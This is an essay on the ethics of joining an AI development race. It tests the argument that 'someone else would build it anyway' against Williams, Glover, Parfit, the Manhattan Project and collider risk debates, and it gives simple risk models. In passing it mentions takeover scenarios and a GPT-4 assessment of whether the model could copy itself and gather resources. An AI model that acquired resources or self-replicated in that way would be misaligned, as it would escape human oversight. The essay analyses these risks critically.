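George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife's job, which supports them and their small children, puts the family under strain. An older colleague offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague answers that the laboratory will carry on whatever George decides, and if he refuses, the job will go to a man without scruples who will push the research along faster.

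Bernard Williams told this story in 1973 in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, a debate in print with J. J. C. Smart. He thought a utilitarian would have to say that George should obviously take the job, and that this was wrong, or at least far from obvious. AI developers rely on the colleague's argument when they say that rivals would go ahead anyway. It can mean any of three things:

- My act changes nothing, because someone else will do the same if I don't.
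- My act makes things less bad, because whoever replaced me would do more harm.
- Other people's wrongdoing lowers my own duty, so I may do what they are doing.

George's colleague first claims that the laboratory will exist whether or not George takes the job, and then that the research will go more slowly if he does.

### Whether an act that changes nothing can be wrong

Jonathan Glover (1975) discussed the excuse in his essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He observed that few of us take it seriously in cases like George's, although anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences will find it very hard to rebut.

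In Glover's best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The following week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover replied that if it takes a hundred such acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. He limited this principle of divisibility to harms that build up gradually. In an election, by contrast, a vote that doesn't affect the result has no share in producing it.

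Racing pressure builds up gradually, so a new AI company that leads its rivals to cut a few days from their safety tests can't dismiss that effect as too small to count. But the fact that small effects count doesn't answer the claim that someone else would step in. If one bandit decides not to steal beans from a village and another bandit takes them instead, the villagers lose just as much.

For a consequentialist, the remaining reasons to refuse are side effects. Glover thought that acts of moral independence weaken social pressure and make people less deferential towards the powerful. Accepting the excuse could also help people rationalise all kinds of terrible behaviour. According to Pomona College's course notes, *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), Glover discusses keeping the argument "esoteric", known only to a few people, as a remedy. AI executives have instead made the argument in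 public, where every rival can use it.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gave a reply that doesn't depend on side effects. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act alone makes no difference. The group responsible is the smallest one that would have prevented the harm if all its members had acted differently.

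Suppose five companies would each build a dangerous system whatever the others did. By Parfit's reasoning, the five together endanger everyone, and none of them is excused by the fact that the other four would have built one anyway.

Parfit's reasoning still lets someone defend an act on the grounds that it makes things less bad. In another of his cases, someone has poisoned a man, who will soon die in pain. A second person saves somebody else's life in a way that also kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Parfit thinks the second person acts rightly. A company that joined a race and really did lower the total risk might be in a similar position.

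Williams had a different objection, that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, as opposed to what we fail to stop others doing. George's opposition to these weapons is also one of the commitments his life is built around, and utilitarians ask him to drop it as soon as someone else's plans make that useful. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity. But he didn't think integrity always outweighs the consequences. In a companion case, a captain will shoot twenty captives unless a visitor called Jim shoots one of them, and Williams thought Jim should probably do it.

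Integrity gives an engineer a reason to turn down a job, but it matters less in deciding what a company should do. A company doesn't have a life built around its commitments, and the people it endangers care mainly about the size of the risk.

Other people's wrongdoing can weaken some of our duties. If two states agree to limit their missiles and one cheats, the other may be free to build more, because its duty came from the agreement. But a developer's duty not to endanger bystanders is owed to the bystanders, who have broken no agreement, so a rival's recklessness can't cancel it. Similarly, a driver may not speed past a school just because the car in front does. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) describes a further objection based on fairness, which is that taking an unfair advantage is bad even if it places no extra burden on anyone.

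The claim that someone worse would otherwise build the technology is the one most worth testing because, unlike the other two, it could show that building the technology leaves people safer.

### A test for joining the race

Suppose the developers already in a race would cause a catastrophe with probability r. A more careful developer joins. It wins with probability p, and its own system would then cause a catastrophe with probability a. Its arrival also changes the risk if one of the others wins, from r to s. Joining lowers the total risk only if

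pa + (1 − p)s < r.

The newcomer reduces the overall risk only if it raises its rivals' risk by less than p(r − a)/(1 − p). With p = 0.3, a = 10% and r = 20%, it does harm once s exceeds about 24.3%. Although the newcomer is half as dangerous as its rivals, raising their risk by about 4.3 percentage points would cancel the benefit of its extra care.

The table shows the highest value of s at which joining does no harm, when the rivals' risk starts at 20%.

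| Newcomer's chance of winning | Its own risk is 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.7% | 21.1% | 20.6% |
| 30% | 26.4% | 24.3% | 22.1% |
| 50% | 35.0% | 30.0% | 25.0% |

A newcomer that will probably lose can justify adding very little risk, because it speeds up its rivals in every case but replaces them in only a few. The value of a also has to be the risk the newcomer will run when competitors are close behind. A founder who plans for a 5% risk but ends up running a 15% risk has moved from the left-hand column to the right-hand one.

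Joining can also lower the rivals' risk. The newcomer might publish safety research that others use, set a standard that customers come to expect, or support laws that bind everyone. If s fell from 20% to 18% in the example, the total would be 15.6%. A newcomer that lowered s would do good even if it had no chance of winning, though a research institute might have some of the same effects without joining the race.

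The test assumes that only the winner can cause a catastrophe. That fits a race in which one system takes control of everything, but it fits less well if several companies deploy systems of similar power within months of each other. In that case, the newcomer adds a system instead of replacing a more dangerous one. If the newcomer's risk and its rivals' risk are independent, the total is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − s), which is 28% when a is 10% and s is still 20%. Joining then helps only if the newcomer's influence cuts its rivals' risk from 20% to below about 11%.

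George's case also differs from a company's in that he would do good by being less zealous than his replacement, so the worse he is at the job, the better. A company that works slowly falls behind and loses its chance of winning and much of its influence, so it has to be good at building the thing it fears.

### Founders who distrusted earlier founders

At most one developer can be the safest. But each new founder could be right that their company is safer than all the existing ones, and still raise the overall risk by joining. Suppose the first developer alone would bring a 20% risk. Each newcomer is two percentage points safer than the previous one, but each arrival makes everyone hurry, which adds three points to every developer's risk. If all are equally likely to win, the overall risk is 22% with two developers, 24% with three and 26% with four.

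Häggström, drawing on a 2024 history by Connor Leahy and colleagues, describes roughly this sequence. DeepMind set out to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders had similar ideals but distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic and later xAI.

The founders' words support some parts of this account better than others. When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, it spoke of benefiting humanity without needing to earn a financial return, and it criticised no rival. But in May 2015, Altman had written to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop AI, and that if it was coming anyway, someone other than Google should get there first. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. Altman's email became public through Musk's later lawsuit.

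Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 and introduced it as a research group working on reliable and interpretable systems. Amodei has since said in interviews that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive and that it is better to pursue your own. That implies disagreement with OpenAI, but "distrust" may be too strong a word for it. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, was blunter and accused it of abandoning its open, non-profit character. When he launched xAI in 2023, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could but didn't think a pause was realistic.

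So at least two of these companies began with someone arguing that AI was coming anyway and that a better developer should build it. Altman also said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", a remark Häggström likens to one of Robert Oppenheimer's. If that were a complete explanation, it would hardly matter who built AI, and there would have been little reason to found OpenAI.

A founder who knows this history should be less sure of being the exception. If four founders each think their own company is the safest and have equally good evidence, at least three are mistaken. Without further evidence, such as a rival's record of ignoring failed tests, a founder should assume their company is about as dangerous as the others. Then a equals r, so the permitted rise in the rivals' risk is zero and joining helps only if it makes the others safer.

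### Why Anthropic builds at the frontier

Anthropic gave its reasons in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023). Like Bostrom, it argued that researchers may need very capable systems to study the most serious safety problems. It added that some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic acknowledged that safety research could speed up the technology it was meant to make safe. It said it had finished a first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing anything to the public.

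These are reasons for careful people to have access to the most capable models, but they don't show that a company has to sell such models or compete for the lead. The case for selling is that training the models is expensive and customers pay for it, but those customers also give rivals a reason to hurry.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is untenable because the recipe for building it is so simple. If one company held back, others would build it "nearly as fast". If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian states would carry on. He sees no way to persuade them to stop, because AI has so much economic and military value and there is no means of enforcing a halt.

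He does think a modest slowdown is possible. He argues that denying China advanced chips and the equipment to make them would delay it by a few years. The democracies could then use part of that lead to build more carefully, while shared laws and industry standards kept their own companies from undercutting one another.

The point about authoritarian states applies to a halt by all the democracies together. It has little bearing on whether Anthropic should be in the race, since OpenAI and Google would still be there if it left. If others would build the technology nearly as fast, that supports the claim that Anthropic's leaving would change nothing, but then its staying doesn't make anything less bad either. To show that its presence helps, Anthropic needs evidence that its own systems are safer or that it makes its rivals safer.

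Amodei offers modest evidence that careful practices can spread. He says that other companies have adopted parts of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written set of values. Since 2025 Anthropic has also run filters that block help with biological weapons, which in some models account for nearly 5% of the cost of answering users. Only some other companies have built such filters, and he fears that companies may drop them to save money. This evidence comes from an interested party and doesn't measure how much Anthropic has sped up the race in the meantime.

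He is also more confident in his forecast about slowing down than he is elsewhere in the essay. He criticises people who consider an AI takeover inevitable for treating a vague argument about incentives as proof. But his claim that nobody could persuade authoritarian states to slow down is also a forecast based on incentives, and no government has yet faced that situation. In reply to the argument about China, Häggström says its leaders are probably no keener than American ones to destroy the world. That is a fair point if both sides recognise the danger, but a government that thinks the danger is small may press on without wanting to destroy anything.

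#### Joining with doubts

Some Anthropic employees are more pessimistic than its chief executive. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was leaving a large philanthropic funder, where he had studied AI risk for nearly seven years, to help design Claude's character. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits and thinks Anthropic could be the company that causes it. He also thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk.

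Carlsmith doesn't believe that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence currently justify the danger of building it. He thinks even selfish people who cared only about the near future would probably do better if developers waited at least a few years and learned to build it more safely. This matches the earlier worked example, in which existing people did best to wait about five years. The only justification he finds viable is that someone else may build it anyway, and he warns that some versions of this justification are bad, such as wanting "to be part of the action".

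He judges that Anthropic does more good than harm, because it is unusually likely to share safety research, expose alarming behaviour in its models and support regulation. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he adds that this comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and that it may be misleading if the company has drawn too many of the field's safety researchers into one place. He is also wary of counting on Anthropic to do the right thing when that would cripple its business.

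Carlsmith treats his own job as a separate question. Someone who joins a harmful institution will usually strengthen whatever it does, but a particular job may counteract it. So a company could fail the entry test while one of its employees passes a test of their own, as George might. Carlsmith concedes that the value of his job is uncertain, because most of the danger may come from systems that don't follow their instructions, however well those instructions are written.

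Carlsmith also considers an objection based on the prisoner's dilemma, that perhaps a company should stop because it would want every company in its position to stop. He answers that some developers appear determined to continue whatever anyone else does, so they wouldn't stop even if Anthropic did. That seems right about those developers, but it doesn't cover companies that race only because they expect the others to. If three of five developers race for that reason, each citing the other two, then by Parfit's reasoning the three may share responsibility for whatever danger they would remove by stopping together. Carlsmith accepts much of this, since he supports a coordinated halt to the development of superintelligence and thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out alone.

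#### What critics reply

Häggström compares companies that cite rivals and commercial incentives to someone who always betrays the other player in a prisoner's dilemma. In his reply to Amodei's essay, he objects to its closing call to win against the odds, where he thinks Amodei sees himself as a superhero leading humanity along a narrow path to glory. He fears that such a man might launch a superintelligence without asking anyone. According to Quartz, the uncomfortable thesis of Amodei's essay is that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down.

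Even if Anthropic passes the entry test, people can still object that they didn't consent, but the objection is weaker. If joining lowers everyone's risk of dying, they have less reason to object to Anthropic's presence than to the race as a whole. They can still ask who checked the estimate. A company that relies on the argument owes them its figures for p, a, r and s, or at least its reasons for thinking that the risk from its rivals hasn't risen by more than its own care reduces the total risk.

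### How much worse a rival's values must be

A developer may admit that racing makes a catastrophe more likely and still defend it by arguing that a rival's success would also be bad. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a moral case for racing, unlike one based on national interest, requires one side's victory to be much better for the world than the other's. Someone might think so because liberal democracies seem less likely to use total dominance for bad ends.

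How much better depends on the added risk. Let a successful launch by the developer be worth 1, a successful launch by its rival v, and a catastrophe 0. If the developer stays out, the rival launches at risk r. If it races, it wins with probability p, and whoever wins launches at a higher risk, R. Racing is worth (1 − R)[p + (1 − p)v] and staying out is worth (1 − r)v, so racing is better only if

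v < p(1 − R)/[p(1 − R) + (R − r)].

The table gives this limit when the rival alone would launch at a 10% risk.

| Developer's chance of winning | Race raises the risk to 15% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

A developer with a 30% chance of winning can justify doubling the risk from 10% to 20% by racing only if the rival's success would be worth less than about 71% as much as its own. The highest risk it can justify is 10.3% if the rival's success would be worth 99% as much, 12.9% at 90%, and 31% at 50%. If the rival's success would be no better than a catastrophe, the developer can justify any risk below 100%.

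American AI companies criticize one another, but they work under the same laws and promise much the same benefits. Unless one of them plans to seize power, the difference between their values justifies almost no added risk. A company that joins a race against them therefore has to argue that it is more careful, and the entry test applies to that argument.

The argument from values is more serious when the rival is an authoritarian state. Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors he fears, because it combines strong AI, autocratic rule and high-tech surveillance, and he warns of a global totalitarian dictatorship. If such a regime could entrench itself permanently, v might be very low on the impersonal view, though it could be higher on a view that counts only existing people. An authoritarian government with aligned AI might still cure their diseases, and if they then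 lived for centuries at half the quality of life, v would be about 0.5.

The developer's own side may also misuse advanced AI. Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second on his list, because they could turn the same tools on their own citizens. He ranks AI companies fourth, after undemocratic countries with large data centres, and admits that this is awkward for him to say. If a rival's success is worth 0.5, a 20% chance that the winning democracy would rule just as badly lowers the highest acceptable risk from 31% to 27%.

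Officials in Beijing can do the same calculation with the roles reversed. If each side values the other's success at 0.5, each can justify racing, and each adds to the danger the other has to accept. People in Kenya or Peru may see a much smaller difference between the two victories. If they value the worse one at 90% as much as the better one, the race justifies only about three extra percentage points of risk for them, although both racers would accept far more.

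### Joseph Rotblat and the German bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool during the Second World War, thought an atomic bomb was a terrible thing to build, according to his 1985 account, *Leaving the Bomb Project*. He worked on one anyway because German scientists might build it first, and he believed that only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using it. He went to Los Alamos in early 1944.

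Rotblat's reason for working on the bomb depended entirely on the threat of a German one. He recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project. He asked to leave, and was gone by Christmas. Many accounts call him the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds.

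Rotblat asked colleagues why they stayed. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others argued that the bomb could end the war with Japan quickly and save many American lives, and said they would work to prevent its further use once peace came. A few agreed that the project should have ended with the German threat but feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

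The argument about Japan was serious but new. Japan was not close to building a bomb, so the claim that someone worse would build it first no longer applied. People who had joined to deter one enemy now needed to justify using the weapon against another, but they had little occasion to consider this in a project with thousands of staff and a nearly finished bomb. Likewise, an AI developer who builds because of a particular rival should be able to say what evidence about that rival would remove that reason for building.

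Staying did allow some scientists to object from inside. In July 1945 Leo Szilard, who had urged the American government to begin atomic research, organised a petition that about seventy colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory signed. The signers asked the president not to use the bomb on Japan unless the Japanese had been told the terms of surrender and had refused them. The petition had no visible effect on the decision.

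Rotblat's departure didn't stop the bomb either, and at first it couldn't serve as the kind of example Glover had in mind, because the authorities insisted that he keep his reasons from his colleagues. He let them think he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland and did not survive the war. His influence came later, when he helped to found the Pugwash conferences, which brought scientists from both sides of the Cold War together to discuss disarmament. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash.

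## Errors in estimating the risk and in deciding alone

The physicists who stayed at Los Alamos after Rotblat left also had to consider whether the first test of the bomb might kill everyone. The worry began in 1942 at a meeting of about eight physicists in Berkeley, when Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the bomb's heat caused enough of these collisions, the energy they released might cause more, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

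Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to travel to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. In a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Bethe also found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

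Emil Konopinski later studied the problem more thoroughly. The best-known account is report LA-602, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, which remained secret until 1973. Fusion can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains more energy than it loses. The main loss comes from fast electrons, whose radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists deliberately chose the most dangerous assumptions wherever they were unsure. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, though the margin narrowed at temperatures that only far larger bombs could reach.

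"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", a 1946 Los Alamos report, concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a nuclear reaction to spread through the atmosphere, but it couldn't exclude some less simple way for the air to burn. It said that even a fire that stopped after a few hundred metres might cause worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. It called further work "highly desirable" because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

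LA-602 is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the test, so it can't show exactly what the people who approved the test knew, though Häggström tells the story as if they already had this warning. Teller's October 1945 letter to Enrico Fermi is better evidence. Teller thought the risk had been greater at the first test, because the physicists' conclusions then relied on "longer extrapolations from known facts". But he was arguing that the hydrogen bomb would be safe, which gave him a reason to play up the earlier uncertainty.

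The test went ahead on 16 July 1945. Fermi took bets beforehand on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, which Bethe remembered as a joke to relieve the tension. Bethe himself worried that the bomb might fizzle. James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had ignited because the flash was longer and brighter than he expected. Daniel Ellsberg, in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), reported finding no evidence that the scientists ever raised the risk of atmospheric ignition with civilian leaders.

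### Compton's three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which Compton described the scare. By her account, he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been greater than about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

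The figure is unreliable. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Buck's limit as three in one million, while Horgan gives it as one in three million, a ninth as much. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that LA-602 contains nothing from which anyone could derive a probability. Bethe's two explanations of the figure don't fit together well. He wrote in the 1970s that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, but in 2000 he suggested to Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, because Compton never corrected an article that portrayed him as gambling with humanity's future.

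If so, the story is some evidence of how much risk Compton would accept, but not of how large the risk was. Buck also quoted him as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Germany had surrendered by July 1945, so that alternative no longer existed.

### What a harmless test shows

Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that even the oceans would burn only if they contained twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and somebody set off a 20-million-megaton bomb.

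Whether a decision to take a risk was reasonable depends on what the people responsible had good reason to believe when they made it. If a taxi driver has a 99% chance of landing safely when he jumps an opening drawbridge, the jump is a bad risk even when he lands safely. One success is also weak evidence that a risk was small. Suppose that before a test you think it equally likely that the risk is zero and that it is 10%. A harmless result lowers the probability that the risk is 10% only from 50% to about 47%, because a test with a 10% risk would usually be harmless too.

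The physicists' judgement about ignition looks sound, because they had an argument with a safety margin. Their procedure was much weaker, because the people who checked the danger were working on the bomb, and secrecy kept almost everyone else from checking their work.

Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which said the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources, but called for further research. OpenAI released the model anyway. No model had caused a society-wide disaster by August 2025, when he wrote, but he attributes this mostly to the models' limited abilities. A run of harmless releases is weak evidence that a much more capable model will also be harmless.

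### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Suppose that a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain, this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

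Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Scientists can also calculate correctly from a model that leaves something out. In March 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo test to yield 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of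 lithium-7. Fallout hit parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

Sometimes the underlying theory is wrong. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years from how fast it loses heat. His calculation left out the heat from radioactivity, which nobody yet knew about.

Correcting for the chance that an argument is wrong matters most when the estimated risk is tiny. If a reliable argument gives a 10% risk, a 1 in 1,000 chance of error hardly changes the total. More serious doubts could move a 10% estimate up or down, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall.

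A second argument helps if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk of catastrophe in that case is still 1 in 1,000, the possibility of error adds one in a billion to the total risk. Two calculations that rely on the same theory provide less protection, because one mistake in the theory could invalidate both.

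Ord and colleagues apply their reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure should stand, the remaining 10% chance that they are right raises the estimated risk from one in a billion to about one in ten million. The least certain number in the calculation is the risk if the safety argument fails. Many mistakes leave an argument's conclusion intact, and a safety argument can be flawed even when the danger it addresses was never real. So the 1 in 1,000 figure for that risk must be justified separately, as must any much lower figure.

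### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues had particle physics in mind. In 1999 physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York were preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract ordinary nuclei, convert them into strange matter and keep growing until it consumed the Earth.

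Jaffe and colleagues concluded in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" such disasters and that there was no reason to delay. They also took reassurance from the Moon's survival through 4.5 billion years of cosmic-ray collisions similar to those at RHIC. Another group, led by Arnon Dar, used the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate that the chance of disaster was below 2 in 100 million over RHIC's planned ten years of operation.

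Kent multiplied this limit by the world's 6 billion people and got 120 expected deaths. He argued that nobody would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so the limit alone couldn't show that the collider was safe. In the first version of their paper, Jaffe and colleagues described a weaker limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", although it allowed for 600,000 expected deaths. They withdrew such comments after Kent's criticism. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven did not seek a new authorisation based on the revised paper.

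Dar's group also claimed that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. If the annual risk were as high as their limit of 2 in a billion, running it that long would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. When Kent's criticism became public, Alvaro de Rujula, a member of the group who led a panel at the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

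Kent stressed that these figures were upper limits, not estimates. Evidence from the Moon could rule out a large risk, but it was consistent with no risk at all, and Kent accepted that current theory implied there was none. He objected to treating the limits as enough by themselves. The limits also depended on assumptions. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in Dar's argument, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to 0.3%, far more than the risk the argument was meant to exclude.

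The argument from survival also had a gap that nobody corrected until RHIC had been running for five years. Even if such disasters were common in the universe, anyone looking for evidence of them would be on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out in 2005 and got around it by using data on when the Earth formed. They concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, a much more reassuring limit than the original.

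Later advances in string theory also undermined one physicist's reasons for thinking that current accelerators could not produce black holes, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Attention then moved to the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk, put the chance of a black-hole disaster there below 10⁻⁴⁰. When the estimate is that small, almost any doubt about the argument behind it matters more than the estimate.

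Mangano's paper with Steven Giddings is more convincing because it makes three arguments, each covering the case where the previous one fails. Black holes made in the collider should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and then the Earth would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised this structure but wanted a wider group of experts to assess the chance that all three arguments were wrong.

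### When any one of several parties can act

When several parties could each take the same step, the most optimistic one makes the decision. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this can cause trouble even if all of them are well-meaning and unbiased.

Suppose that each judge estimates the value of an act with a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The errors follow a bell curve, and their standard deviation measures how widely they spread. If the act is harmful by one standard deviation, a judge favours it only if their own error is larger than that in the optimistic direction, which happens 16% of the time. With five independent judges, the chance that at least one favours it is

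1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 58%.

The table shows how often a harmful act goes ahead under this model.

| Harm, in standard deviations | One judge decides | Any of 5 can act | Any of 20 can act | Majority vote of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 84% | Over 99% | 17% |
| 1 | 16% | 58% | 97% | 3% |
| 2 | 2% | 11% | 37% | 0.01% |

Rotblat is one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples. In 1939 he realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out he confided in fellow scientists, and Bostrom and colleagues credit this with starting Britain's bomb project. Other scientists were making similar discoveries, so his silence might not have been a safeguard for long.

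#### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is for the parties to share their evidence before anyone acts. But they may not know who else could act, and the information may be dangerous to share, as with instructions for making a virus. Even after sharing all their evidence, they usually still disagree to some extent.

They can also demand a better case before acting. Suppose the true values of possible acts average zero and vary as widely as the judges' errors. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of four judges should then act only if their estimate exceeds one standard deviation. An act that is harmful by one standard deviation would go ahead 9% of the time instead of 50%, while an equally beneficial act would still go ahead 94% of the time. In practice, though, people seldom know how many others could act or how large their errors are. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So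 Cursed* discusses the related safeguard of treating other people's decision not to act as evidence against acting.

Another approach is to let the group decide through a law, a vote or an agreed moratorium. In 1974 American biologists halted research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar the next year agreed on safety guidelines. National law works less well for acts with worldwide effects, because the most permissive country can allow an act that affects everyone.

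The result of a vote also depends on who can vote. If only those able to build superintelligence could vote, the result would be biased towards going ahead, because the vote would exclude people who had decided years earlier that nobody should build it and had therefore taken other jobs. Voting also does little to correct errors that all the voters share. If five developers all trusted the same misleading safety test, their five votes would provide hardly more information than one.

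#### When one party can block a good act

The same arithmetic applies in reverse when an act needs everyone's agreement. If the act is beneficial by one standard deviation, each of five judges supports it 84% of the time, but all five do so only 42% of the time. Each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can block resolutions in this way. Giving everyone a veto therefore stops harmful acts but also stops many good ones, and a majority vote balances these two effects better in this model.

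With AI, the two problems can combine. The developer that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to launch, and also the most likely to refuse to join a pause that the others want.

#### The record of people who acted alone

Conformity would also have prevented some valuable acts. In 1971, Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't, so if he had imagined a vote among those officials and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Bostrom and colleagues respond that people may remember dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that past societies may have been so conformist that they benefited from some extra boldness.

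This is a good objection to a general rule of deference, but it has less force for catastrophic risks. Ellsberg didn't risk everyone's life. No historical record can contain a unilateral act that killed everyone, so even if people who acted alone in the past did good on average, we can infer little from them about how often risking everyone's life ends badly.

### Judging one's own project

The judges in this model want only the common good. Real decision-makers may also have careers, money and reputations at stake, which can affect how they read the evidence even if they are honest.

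*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which having a side seems to have changed how people took in the facts. In one, pairs of people read the file of a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. They earned money for accurately guessing what a judge would award, but the plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $14,500 higher than the defendants'. In a later version, 28% of pairs failed to settle when they learned their roles before reading the file, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards.

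These laboratory experiments involved small stakes, so they can't show how biased the head of an AI company is, but they do suggest that asking people to be fair won't remove the bias. Ord and colleagues expect people's hopes to influence safety models, with a project's advocates leaning towards finding it safe and its opponents towards finding it dangerous. They recommend having one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real. Kent suggested something similar in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, and later added that the debate should involve experts with no stake in the experiment. He also wanted society to agree on an acceptable level of risk well before anyone calculated the actual level. Otherwise the people in charge can decide that whatever figure they get is low enough.

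### How much estimates of AI risk differ

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Their median probability of AI causing extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Both sets of estimates predate the far more capable systems of 2025 and 2026.

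According to Häggström, Amodei put the risk at 10% to 25% in 2023. In September 2025, Amodei gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". That could include outcomes short of extinction, so it isn't directly comparable with the forecasters' 0.38%. But the difference in wording seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than sixtyfold.

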